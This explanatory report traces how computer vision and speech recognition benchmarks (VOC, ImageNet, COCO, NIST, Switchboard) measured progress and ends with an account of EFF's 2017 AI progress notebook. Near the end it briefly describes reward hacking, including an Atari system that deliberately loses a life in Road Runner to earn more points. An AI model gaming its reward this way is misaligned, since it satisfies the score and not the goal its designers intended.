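The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge (VOC), an EU-funded contest, first ran in early 2005 with four classes: motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people. Ponce and colleagues report that the organisers gave the twelve teams two sets of test photographs. The first came from older collections, including Caltech's, and many systems already did nearly as well as they could on such pictures. The second came from new sources, such as Google's image search, and scores on it were lower. Because the same systems were tested on both sets, the results linked the old kind of test to the new one.

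The contest grew to ten classes in 2006 and later to 20. In 2012, its last year, it had 11,540 photographs for training and validation and 10,991 for testing, according to *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues. The main tasks were classification (does the photograph contain a car?), detection (where are the cars?) and segmentation (which pixels belong to a car?).

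In detection, a system draws a box around each object and gives the box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than 50 percent, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the true box around a car is 100 pixels square and the system draws a box of the same size 24 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 7,600 pixels and together cover 12,400. The overlap is 61 percent, so the box counts as correct. A second box around the same car would count as an error.

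The metric is average precision (AP). Suppose the test photographs contain three cars and the system draws five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first, third and fifth boxes are correct. When the system finds the first car, 1 of 1 boxes is correct. By the second car, 2 of 3 are correct, and by the third, 3 of 5. AP is the average of these three fractions, or 75.6 percent. Each car the system misses adds a zero to the average. The score usually reported is the average AP over all classes.

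Until 2009 the organisers sampled precision at 11 fixed points instead, which would give 76.4 percent in this example. They changed the calculation in 2010 because the old one was too crude to separate weak systems. The effect here is small, but scores from before 2010 were calculated slightly differently from later ones.

In 2012 the winning classification system had a mean average precision of 82 percent, ranging from 58 for potted plants to 97 for aeroplanes. The winning detection system averaged only 41 percent, so there was still much room for improvement when the contest ended. Mark Everingham, the key member of the project, died that year. The ImageNet challenge, which had 50 times as many classes, had already been running for two years.

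Researchers kept using VOC's photographs after the contest ended. The deformable part model, the standard method of the VOC years, detects an object by its overall shape and by parts that can shift position. Eckersley and Nasser list two scores for it on the 2007 detection test, 29.0 and 35.4 percent. By 2014 a neural network had reached 59.2 percent on that test, in a category that allowed outside training photographs.

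### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet's organisers took VOC's yearly contest as their model and enlarged it. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training photographs and, from 2011, 100,000 test photographs. In the main task, a system named up to five classes for each photograph and was right if one of them matched the official label. The extra guesses helped with photographs that showed several objects but had only one label. The metric was the share of photographs that a system got wrong:

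| Year | Winner | Error | Share of the previous year's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 28% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 25% |

AlexNet cut the error rate by the most percentage points, but GoogLeNet and ResNet each removed a larger share of the remaining errors. Even this simple series is easy to get wrong. For 2014, Eckersley and Nasser list VGG, the runner-up with 7.4 percent error, instead of GoogLeNet, the winner. They also include a 2015 result of 4.6 percent, labeled as withdrawn.

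The organisers replaced 321 of the test's classes in 2011, removing some whose location in a picture was hard to define, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable because the amount of data stayed about the same, but a similar amount of data doesn't guarantee equal difficulty.

The results of teams that entered in both years give better evidence. The error rate of XRCE, the 2011 winner, rose from 25.8 percent to 27.1 percent in 2012, while the University of Amsterdam's fell from 31.0 to 29.6 percent. Both teams may have changed their systems, but their error rates should have fallen sharply if the 2012 test had been much easier. AlexNet and the 2012 runner-up were tested on the same photographs, so the change of classes cannot explain AlexNet's lead of almost 10 points.

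The classes and test photographs stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, so the fall in the error rate from 16.4 to 6.7 percent is one of the firmest measurements in the vision record. With 100,000 test photographs, chance had little effect on the measured rates. GoogLeNet's true error rate lay between 6.4 and 6.9 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, and VGG's lay between 7.1 and 7.6 percent.

The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says its job as a benchmark was "essentially done" by then. The labels left little room for further progress. Russakovsky and colleagues found that about five of 1,500 test photographs had wrong labels, and they attributed another 24 of GoogLeNet's errors to photographs with several objects. Together these make up 1.9 percent of the sample, close to the winning error rate in 2017. A better system could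 have guessed some of the ambiguous labels, but improvements would increasingly have reflected quirks in the labelling.

### COCO and its stricter metric

Microsoft's COCO benchmark uses crowded, everyday scenes. In *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues wanted researchers to recognise objects as part of understanding a whole scene. They collected 328,000 photographs with 2.5 million outlined objects, of 91 types that a four-year-old could recognise. The released benchmark is smaller, with 80 classes and 1.5 million objects in more than 200,000 labelled photographs, according to *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

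COCO also changed the detection metric. VOC requires an overlap of more than 50 percent, while COCO calculates AP at ten thresholds, from 50 to 95 percent in steps of five, and averages the results. Take the five boxes from the car example, and suppose the three correct ones overlap their cars by 92, 78 and 61 percent:

| Required overlap | Boxes that count as correct | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 55 and 60% | First, third and fifth | 75.6% |
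| 65, 70 and 75% | First and third | 55.6% |
| 80, 85 and 90% | First | 33.3% |
| 95% | None | 0% |

The average is 49.3 percent, so the same boxes on the same photographs score 26 points lower under COCO's rule. The size of the drop depends on how tightly the boxes fit, so two systems with equal VOC scores can have quite different COCO scores. A system can also raise its COCO score just by drawing more accurate boxes around objects it already finds.

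The neural-network detector in *Fast R-CNN* (2015) scored 35.9 percent on COCO's photographs under VOC's rule and 19.7 percent under COCO's own. The change of metric alone cut its score by 45 percent.

COCO has a second task, in which systems outline each object instead of drawing a box around it. *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020) lists a 2019 score of 43.9 percent on this task, for a system that used extra training data. That score is not a continuation of Fast R-CNN's 19.7 percent, which was for boxes.

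### Better methods or more training data?

Keeping old test photographs can make it easier to compare results across years. From 2009, VOC's organisers added new photographs each year without removing earlier ones, so every later entrant also labelled the 2009 test set. Everingham and colleagues used that set to compare all entries from 2009 to 2012, much as SAT researchers use a fixed set of problems.

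The best classification score rose for all 20 classes over those years, although it fell at times for some of them. Detection improved for most classes but less clearly, and the best overall segmentation score rose steadily. The three best detectors of 2012 generally confused one kind of object with another less often than those of 2009, but they more often drew boxes around background.

In this comparison, the test stayed the same but the training set grew. Entrants had 7,054 photographs for training and validation in 2009 and 11,540 in 2012, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra examples. Small differences between entries can also be due to chance. Torralba and Efros note in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that a statistical test found no significant difference among the eight best algorithms in the 2010 contest.

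ImageNet's organisers tried to separate the effect of training data from that of better methods. They had added a detection contest with 200 classes in 2013, and the winning AP rose from 22.6 percent that year to 43.9 percent in 2014. But they had also enlarged the training set, and the 2014 winner had used extra photographs from the classification task. The University of Amsterdam's results, which Russakovsky and colleagues report, allow a step-by-step comparison on the same test set:

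| Amsterdam's system | Training photographs | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 version | 2013 detection set | 22.6% |
| 2013 version | 2014 detection set | 26.3% |
| 2014 version | 2014 detection set | 32.0% |
| 2014 version | 2014 detection set and classification set | 35.4% |

The new method added 5.7 points and the two additions of data added 7.1, so more than half of this team's improvement came from data. Other teams' results were similar, with each addition worth between one and four points.

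Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that better methods, and not just more data, explained the 21-point rise in the winning score. If the 2014 winner gained as much from data as Amsterdam did, data accounted for about a third of the rise, which supports their conclusion. The split is approximate because a better method may also make better use of extra photographs, so the two gains need not add up, as with old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers.

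### Links between the benchmarks

Some detection methods have scores on more than one benchmark, but these scores don't give a consistent conversion even between two editions of VOC. Eckersley and Nasser list R-CNN, the predecessor of Fast R-CNN, at 58.5 percent on the 2007 test and 53.7 percent on the 2010 test. They list another method, Regionlets, at 41.7 and 39.7. These scores suggest that the 2010 test was two to five points harder. But a 2010 method called latent hierarchical structural learning has 29.6 on the 2007 test and 36.0 on the 2010 test, which suggests that the 2010 test was about six points easier. Researchers may have changed the method or its training data between the two tests.

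R-CNN and its successor, Fast R-CNN, also provide a rough link from VOC to COCO. Fast R-CNN was the better detector, yet under the same 50 percent rule it scored 35.9 on COCO, compared with R-CNN's 58.5 on VOC 2007. COCO's photographs and classes were therefore at least 22 points harder for this family of detectors. COCO's own metric lowered the score by another 16 points. A chart combining the two benchmarks would show the state of the art falling from above 58 percent to below 20 while detectors were improving.

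This single link shows that the new test caused the apparent fall, but it can't be used to convert VOC scores into COCO scores. It also comes from only one family of detectors, which might have drawn looser boxes than others or had more trouble with small objects.

The link between VOC and ImageNet's detection contest has more than one system, and the result is not encouraging. The 2013 scores below come from Russakovsky and colleagues and the VOC scores from Eckersley and Nasser. The ImageNet entry in the first row built on the deformable part model and may not have been identical to the VOC version:

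| Method | VOC 2010 | ImageNet detection |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.4% | 10.5% |
| Amsterdam's 2013 method | 40.4% | 22.6% |
| R-CNN | 53.7% | 31.4% |

The first two methods differ by 7.0 points on VOC and 12.1 on ImageNet, so one ImageNet point corresponds to about 0.6 VOC points. The second and third differ by 13.3 points on VOC and 8.8 on ImageNet, so one ImageNet point corresponds to 1.5 VOC points. The 2014 winner's 43.9 percent on ImageNet converts to 61 percent on VOC at the first rate and 73 percent at the second.

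Training data may explain the difference. R-CNN was pretrained on ImageNet's large classification set for both detection tasks, and this may have helped more on VOC, which had fewer training photographs. If so, the conversion rate between the two benchmarks changed with the dominant method.

### Dataset bias

A benchmark's photographs can differ from those of other benchmarks in ways that systems learn to exploit. Torralba and Efros tested this by training a program to tell which of twelve data sets a picture came from. It was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. Even with cropped pictures of cars from five data sets, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Caltech's cars mostly faced sideways, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

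They then trained the same kind of classifier to find pictures of cars, using one data set at a time, and tested each version on all the others. These are the APs for three of the six data sets:

| Trained on | Tested on Caltech-101 | Tested on VOC 2007 | Tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9% | 19.5% | 33.1% |
| VOC 2007 | 44.2% | 35.2% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet | 52.3% | 36.0% | 57.4% |

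The Caltech-trained classifier scored more than twice as high as the VOC-trained one on Caltech's pictures, but only a little over half as high on VOC's. No formula can convert scores between two benchmarks that rank the same systems in opposite orders. Across all six data sets, mean average precision fell from 53 percent on a classifier's own data set to 28 percent on the others.

Torralba and Efros concluded that Caltech-101 "should have been retired long ago". VOC and ImageNet did comparatively well, since classifiers trained on them did better on unfamiliar pictures. The car classifier trained on VOC lost an average of 7 percent of its score when tested on other data sets, compared with 73 percent for the one trained on Caltech-101. This is some evidence that the move from Caltech-101 to VOC improved what researchers were measuring, although it broke the series of scores.

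Torralba and Efros described each new data set as a reaction against the faults of earlier ones. Caltech-101 replaced professional stock photographs with pictures from the internet, later collections replaced its centred objects with complex scenes, and VOC brought stricter testing. But the replacements had biases too, partly in the pictures that did not contain the object. When Torralba and Efros tested VOC's car detector against background pictures from all six data sets instead of VOC's alone, its average precision fell from 56 to 47 percent.

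### How people scored on ImageNet

ImageNet's well-known human baseline of about 5 percent error comes from just one of two annotators. Russakovsky and colleagues had them classify test photographs on a web page built for the task, which showed each photograph beside a list of the 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures per class. The annotators chose five classes for each photograph and took about a minute on average, though some dog breeds took several minutes.

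The first annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 test photographs with an error rate of 5.1 percent. GoogLeNet got 6.8 percent of the same photographs wrong, and the difference was statistically significant. The second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0 percent. In almost half of these errors, the annotator had failed to notice that the right class was on the list.

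The task tested memory and specialist knowledge as well as eyesight. Of the first annotator's errors, 37 percent were confusions between similar things, such as breeds of dog, and 24 percent came from overlooking a class. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds. It had more trouble with small or thin objects and with photographs altered with a colour filter. Small or thin objects accounted for about a fifth of its errors and none of the annotator's.

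When machines passed people depends on which human score is used. The winning system of 2013, with an error rate of 11.7 percent, was already slightly better than the second annotator. On the 204 photographs that both people labelled, both were wrong in 2.4 percent of cases, and no winning system had a lower error rate until 2017. Both human scores are uncertain because the samples are small, but they show how much practice and teamwork matter.

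Machines are usually said to have passed human performance on ImageNet in 2015. In February of that year, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94 percent and described it as the first published result to surpass human performance on this test, but warned that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. The first annotator's error rate, the human baseline, was 5.1 percent on 1,500 photographs. That sample gives a sampling error of about 1.1 points either way, so the two scores are effectively tied. ResNet's 3.6 percent in December was the first winning score clearly below the baseline, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives ResNet the credit.

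### Did researchers overfit the old tests?

When many researchers use one test set for years, they may keep methods that happen to suit its photographs. VOC's organisers saw some evidence of this in 2007, when they published the test answers and people could tune their systems to improve their test scores. From 2008 the organisers kept the answers secret, scored entries on their own server, and limited how often a team could submit results for earlier years. ImageNet's organisers also withheld the answers, except those for 2010, which they later released.

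In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of reuse had inflated benchmark scores. They collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images. If reuse had inflated the old scores, newer models should have lost more accuracy on the new images than older models did, because the newer models' developers had had more chances to adapt to the old test.

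Accuracy fell on the new test, but newer models lost less than older ones. Each percentage point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. To take invented numbers, an older model might fall from 60 to 46 percent correct and a newer one from 80 to 69, widening the newer model's lead from 20 points to 23.

The improvements carried over to photographs that nobody had used before, which supports ImageNet's record of progress. But accuracy dropped on the new photographs even though they came from a nearly identical process, so the old scores overstated how well models would do on new data. Recht and colleagues took this as a sign that classifiers still could not cope reliably with small changes in their data.

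The experiment also doesn't rule out the wider problem that Torralba and Efros found. A model could learn the habits of ImageNet's photographers and labellers, do well on a second set of ImageNet pictures, and still fail on pictures from elsewhere. And the result doesn't show how much tuning affected scores on VOC 2007 or Caltech-101, where researchers had the test answers.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2025 and 2026

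Caltech-101 can still be downloaded, and its creators published a version with a permanent record in 2022. VOC's organisers planned to keep the test answers for 2008 to 2012 secret and leave their server open, with a leaderboard for later entries. This would let researchers extend the old series without another contest.

The ImageNet contest is now mainly of historical interest. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook from September 2026, uses the winning scores from 2010 to 2017 to show how the field developed. Researchers still use the contest's photographs to estimate how much the computing needed to reach a given accuracy has fallen.

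COCO is still used for detection. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of ways to interpret object detectors, calls it one of the most comprehensive and reputable data sets for the task. The survey reports an average of 7.7 objects per photograph and notes the unusual angles and partly hidden objects, the kinds of variation that Ponce and colleagues had found missing from Caltech-101.

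## How did speech recognition track progress across changing test sets?

Speech researchers also kept changing their benchmarks, but for about two decades the US standards institute NIST ran the main tests and plotted the results on one chart, with a separate curve for each task. NIST began working with the researchers in the mid-1980s, according to *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation* (Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo). It supplied recordings and scored every team's transcripts by the same rules.

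### Word error rate

The metric was word error rate. A scoring program lines up a system's transcript with a reference transcript written by people, in the way that leaves the fewest differences. It counts the words that the system replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

*Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) quotes the sentence "Are there fourteen ships at sea" from an early benchmark. If a system writes "there forty ships at the sea", it has left out "are", replaced "fourteen" with "forty" and added "the". With three errors in six words, its word error rate is 50 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because added words count as errors. It counts a wrong number of ships and a stray "the" equally.

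Before scoring, NIST standardized spelling variants, expanded contractions and treated some words, such as "uh", as optional. These rules make little difference when a system gets 40 percent of the words wrong, but they can change which of two systems scores better when both have error rates near 5 percent.

### From naval queries to meetings

In Resource Management, one of the first benchmarks, people read aloud queries for a naval database, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Lippmann reports that the best error rate fell from roughly 20 percent to 3.6 percent in about four years. These systems used a grammar that listed which words could follow which. Without it, the best error rate was 17 percent.

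The next task was air travel queries, which people made up as they spoke. *DARPA Resource Management and ATIS Benchmark Test Poster Session* (Pallett, 1991) describes the first recognition test on them. One of the nine speakers said "uh" 24 times in 12 sentences, and the error rate for that speaker was 50 percent. A participant estimated that the overall error rate would be close to 15 percent without the two worst speakers.

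Changes in the test material could hide progress. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994) reports that the best systems failed on 13.2 percent of spoken air travel queries in 1993, up from 11.0 percent the year before. The systems had to answer the queries, not just transcribe them. Failures fell from 10.2 to 8.9 percent on queries that made sense on their own, but rose from 12.5 to 17.5 percent on queries that depended on earlier ones, and the new test had more of these. NIST suspected that broader rules about which queries counted as answerable had let in harder ones.

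NIST also tested systems on sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. To make comparisons fairer, it required each team to submit at least one result using standard training data and a standard grammar. Scores still depended on the speakers. In one 1993 test, the three of ten speakers with unusually high error rates all spoke at 165 to 175 words a minute, compared with about 115 to 145 for the others.

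Tests then moved to broadcast news, where the lowest error rate fell from 16.2 percent to 13.5 percent in a year, according to *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998). By 2002 the rate was approaching six times that of people, and researchers began to move to recordings of meetings. Fiscus and colleagues explain that testing becomes expensive as systems get closer to human performance, because ambiguities in the reference transcript make up more of the measured errors. Researchers therefore began looking for a harder task well before systems matched people on broadcast news.

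These are early and later error rates for five of the curves. The last column gives the average yearly reduction as a share of the errors:

| Task | Period | Early | Later | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read naval queries | Four years to about 1991 | About 20% | 3.6% | 35% |
| Telephone conversation (Switchboard) | About 1994–1996 | About 67% | About 40% | 23% |
| Broadcast news | 1997–1998 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 17% |
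| Meetings, headset microphones | 2004–2007 | 32.7% | 25.7% | 8% |
| Meetings, distant microphones | 2004–2007 | 53.6% | 40.6% | 9% |

### The history chart

The version of NIST's chart that Fiscus and colleagues published covers 1988 to 2007. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so a fall in the error rate from 40 to 20 percent looks as large as a fall from 4 to 2. This helps readers compare how quickly errors fell on easy and hard tasks. A band from 2 to 4 percent shows the range of human error in transcription.

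NIST kept the curves for different tasks separate. A single line through the lowest error rates in the table would fall to 3.6 percent in 1991, jump to 67 percent when tests began using telephone conversation, drop to 13.5 percent for broadcast news and rise to 53.6 percent for meetings. Separate curves make it clear that the jumps came from harder tasks.

Two results that Lippmann reports support this interpretation. The system that got about 67 percent of the words wrong on Switchboard was among the best of its time on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. In an experiment by Mitch Weintraub, people held telephone-style conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The error rate was 52.6 percent for the conversations and 28.8 percent for the readings. Since the words were the same, the way people spoke accounted for almost half of the errors in the conversations.

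The chart cannot show how much harder one task was than another, and even a single curve can mix changes in the systems with changes in the test. For conference meetings recorded with distant microphones, the best error rates from 2004 to 2007 were 53.6, 38.1, 46.3 and 40.6 percent. The rate probably rose in 2006 because that year's recordings were harder, not because systems got much worse. NIST's *ASR Metrics* also warns against directly comparing one set of broadcast results with the main broadcast news benchmark, because the transcripts, the choice of recordings and the scoring all differed.

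The human band is also misleading for the easier tasks. The one person who took a version of the naval query test got only 3 of 2,561 words wrong, or about 0.1 percent. A machine error rate of 3.6 percent on naval queries falls inside the band, which wrongly suggests that machines had caught up with people by 1991. Lippmann gives a human error rate of roughly 0.4 percent for business news read into good microphones, and 4 percent for Switchboard.

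### Switchboard and the claim of human parity

According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, NIST last tested systems on English telephone speech in autumn 2004, and the last meeting test it lists was in 2009. But researchers kept using the telephone test that NIST (2000) had run in March 2000. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* reprinted the history chart with a newer result on the Switchboard task marked on it. The EFF project and the AI Index later included Switchboard scores as well.

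The 2000 test has two parts of about 21,000 words each. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Strangers tend to speak more formally, which makes their speech easier to transcribe.

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity on both parts. To measure how well professional transcribers did on an ordinary working day, they slipped the test recordings into the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm. One person transcribed each recording, and a second listened and corrected errors.

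An IBM team doubted the result and commissioned its own measurement. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three experienced transcribers work independently, each taking 12 to 14 times the length of the recording. A fourth, more senior transcriber then checked each transcript. These are the competing error rates:

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
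|---|---|---|
| People, older estimate given by Lippmann | 4% | – |
| People, Microsoft's measurement | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| People, IBM's measurement, average of three | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| People, IBM's measurement, best of three | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The 4 percent figure comes from different Switchboard recordings. Linguists and speech scientists listened repeatedly and voted on difficult passages to check more than 14,000 words transcribed by court reporters and temporary workers. Xiong and colleagues complained that the figure could be traced only to a "personal communication". Human error depends heavily on how much time and care people take. Xiong and colleagues cite error rates on a 2003 test of 4.1 to 4.5 percent for extremely careful transcription and 9.6 percent for quick transcription.

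On Switchboard, Microsoft's claimed lead over human transcribers was 0.1 points, or about 21 words. Sampling error alone is about 0.3 points either way for each score, even if errors on different words are independent. The scoring rules also matter at this scale. Microsoft's system mistook a hesitation such as "uh" for an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" 29 times, which is more errors than the entire lead. The result supports a tie between the system and the transcribers it was compared with, and IBM's measurement suggests that more careful transcribers would have beaten it.

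The CallHome results are the stronger evidence against parity. IBM's best transcriber made about a third fewer errors than IBM's system, and even the average of the three transcribers was almost three percentage points better. The two human measurements differ mainly because Microsoft's transcribers left out more words. They omitted "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. Xiong and colleagues thought that professionals might prefer to skip words they were unsure of, or be under pressure to work quickly.

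Recorded conversations have no objectively correct transcript. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that speakers share background knowledge that transcribers lack, and that people also wrote the reference transcripts for this test. Part of every error rate in the table therefore reflects disagreement between listeners.

### Had systems been fitted to the test?

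By 2017 researchers had been testing on the same recordings for 17 years. Saon and colleagues noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Neural networks are good at memorising how particular people speak, so this overlap probably lowered the error rate. Most of the training data also consisted of similar conversations between strangers, which may be why machines did so much worse on CallHome.

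To check whether recent progress was real, the IBM team also tested its networks on four other sets of recordings that researchers had not used for more than a decade. Successive improvements to one network cut its errors by 10 percent on Switchboard, from 8.0 to 7.2 percent, and by between 8 and 12 percent on the four other sets. The gains carried over almost fully, much as Recht and colleagues later found for ImageNet. But the improved network's error rate was higher on those sets, at 9.6 to 10.7 percent. The recordings may be harder, but the comparison shows that a Switchboard score is a poor guide to error rates on other telephone speech.

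Microsoft later reported a 5.1 percent error rate on Switchboard, matching that of IBM's best transcriber. *A Comparison of Online Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and the Nonverbal Responses* (2019) cites this figure alongside much higher error rates from research on distant speech, including 52.0 percent with eight distant microphones and 29.6 percent with individual headsets.

### Benchmarks and everyday speech

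Speech recognition systems were already known to make more errors in practical use than in tests. On a slide from the period of the NIST tests, ISIP, a university speech laboratory, put error rates in the field at two to four times those in an evaluation. After the claims of human parity, several groups measured the gap again. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) ran three leading commercial systems on real conversations and on a public telephone benchmark, and found error rates significantly higher than the best published results. Most of these researchers worked for Avaya, a communications company, and the conversations came from an internal collection, so outsiders could not easily repeat that part of the test.

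*ASR4REAL* (2021) gives more detail. It tested systems on LibriSpeech, a benchmark of people reading books aloud, and on two collections of conversation, Buckeye and CORAAL. Here are the median error rates per speaker for three of the models:

| Model | Buckeye | CORAAL | CORAAL, upper working class | CORAAL, lower working class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB transformer | 36.8% | 64.9% | 39.3% | 70.0% |
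| SB crdnn | 42.2% | 78.3% | 53.3% | 81.4% |
| W2v base | 39.1% | 67.3% | 43.4% | 77.3% |

Error rates were several times higher on Buckeye than on LibriSpeech. The ranking of systems also changed, as it did for the car classifiers Torralba and Efros tested. Google's commercial system did worst on LibriSpeech and best on Buckeye. The CORAAL results show that an average over many speakers can hide large differences between social groups.

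By 2021, machines made far fewer errors on read speech than the usual human baseline. *wer are we*, a crowdsourced table on GitHub, lists human word error rates of 5.83 percent on the easier part of LibriSpeech and 12.69 percent on the harder part. HuBERT, a 2021 system, had rates of 1.8 and 2.9 percent. But that same year, some models still got more than a third of the words wrong in ordinary conversation.

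*How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google, 2021) proposed that new benchmarks cover a range of uses and kinds of speaker. It also reviewed alternatives to word error rate, which was still the standard metric. Human error rates from the parity dispute have remained in use. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* gives 5.8 percent as the low end of human error and notes that other studies use it as a benchmark, although all three of IBM's transcribers had done better than that on Switchboard after their transcripts were checked.

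## What did the EFF project record, and why did it stop?

The chess, vision and speech records each covered one field. In June 2017, Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) tried to bring such records together. They published an online notebook, a web page that combines text, tables and charts with the code that produces them, and invited researchers to add results. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, Eckersley called it a pilot project and said EFF wanted to find out the ratio of hype to real progress.

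### Purpose and sources

EFF's interest was mainly in policy. In the launch post, which InformationWeek's *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers* attributes to Eckersley and Gennie Gebhart, EFF argued that badly designed machine learning can violate privacy, threaten safety and perpetuate inequality, and that journalists, policymakers and users should be able to anticipate such problems. Forecasting was not one of the project's aims. Eckersley and Nasser wrote that they didn't know when human-level AI would arrive and that the project was not meant to find out.

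The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, supported the work, and people at OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute discussed it with the team. Eckersley and Nasser took much of the data from existing collections, merging Benenson's vision tables, Synnaeve's speech table, the SSDF chess ratings and Grace's data on six domains with lists by Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Sarah Constantin, among others. Where these had gaps, the team took results directly from research papers.

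### How the notebook was organised

The notebook had a hierarchy of problems, metrics and measurements. A problem was a task, which could contain smaller subproblems. Each problem could have several metrics, and a measurement was one system's score on one metric at a particular date.

For example, the problem "Vision" contains the subproblem "Image classification", which has ImageNet as one of its metrics. ImageNet has nine measurements, each with a date, a system, an error rate and a source. The error rate fell by 92 percent between the first measurement, 28.19 percent for NEC-UIUC in August 2010, and the last, 2.25 percent for SE-ResNet152 in July 2017. The notebook lists ImageNet as solved.

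Eckersley and Nasser wanted a metric to specify the training data as well as the task, because a system that learns from fewer examples has done something harder. They did this for bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions from Facebook, with one metric for systems trained on 10,000 examples of each kind of question and another for systems trained on 1,000. A system called QRN answered 99.7 percent of the questions correctly with the larger training set and 90.1 percent with the smaller one, while another, DMN+, fell from 97.2 to 66.8 percent. Only the version with more training data counted as solved. The ImageNet metric didn't specify the training data, so gains on it can reflect more data as well as better methods.

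Some problems had tags showing how they compared with human ability. The tag "agi" (artificial general intelligence) meant that most capable people can do the task, "super" that only the best people or organisations can, and "verysuper" that no person or organisation can. Eckersley and Nasser called human performance a "very arbitrary standard" but a familiar one. They left the "agi" tag off the problem of avoiding reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, because people are also only partly resistant to it, and they gave addiction as an example. In the August 2017 version of the notebook, 27 problems were tagged "agi", two "super" and none "verysuper".

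Each metric also had a status of "solved", "not solved" or a question mark. Many had a target score, and the status apparently depended on whether any system had reached it. The question mark seems to mean that the metric had no target. For example, one metric without a target has a question mark in the listing even though its code sets it to unsolved.

The reliability of a "solved" status depended on the target chosen for the task. The notebook lists speech recognition on Switchboard as solved, although the best error rate it records, 5.5 percent, was still worse than that of IBM's best human transcriber.

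Three other metrics counted as solved without any measurements, only because researchers had published a method. One was federated learning, a way to train a system on many users' data without collecting it in one place. The other two were methods for equalising a classifier's error rates across groups of people. Eckersley and Nasser marked the whole problem of correcting such bias as solved, although these two metrics covered only two of the three standards of fairness they described in their notes.

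### What the totals counted

The archived page no longer includes the tables and totals, but two versions from 2017 still do. In the earlier one, whose newest result dates from 21 August, Eckersley and Nasser counted 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements. They listed 61 of the metrics (47 percent) as solved, and 34 problems had no metric.

It would be a mistake to conclude that AI had solved about half of what researchers were working on. Of the 129 metrics, 58 were scores on games for the Atari 2600, an old home video console that researchers used to test systems that learn by trial and error. This is how the listing breaks down:

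| | Solved | Not solved | Question mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 46 | 12 | 0 | 58 |
| Everything else | 15 | 15 | 41 | 71 |
| All metrics | 61 | 27 | 41 | 129 |

Atari games made up 45 percent of the metrics and 75 percent of the solved ones. Counting them as one metric would lower the solved share from 47 percent to 21 or 22 percent. But that figure is also misleading, because more than half of the other metrics weren't marked as either solved or unsolved. Of those that were, exactly half were solved.

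Atari's share is large because papers on game-playing systems typically reported scores on dozens of games in one table, and the team had a program for extracting results from such tables. Most games have around 20 measurements, so Atari probably supplied about two thirds of all measurements too. In the same version, translation had three metrics and computer chess had one, whose record goes back to 1984.

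The Atari scores also mixed different test conditions. Some tests began after a random delay of up to 30 moves, and others began from a position taken from a human expert's game. The best score on Amidar was 2,354.5 with a random delay and 283.9 from an expert's position. The notebook labels each result but puts both kinds of test in one series. A high score also doesn't always mean good play. Eckersley and Nasser noted that in Road Runner, which counted as solved, a system may deliberately lose a life to stay on the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second.

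### Problems without a metric

The 34 problems without a metric made up 60 percent of the list. They included many of the problems closest to EFF's concerns, such as explaining a system's decisions, finding security bugs, avoiding harmful side effects and treating people fairly when they hide their personal data.

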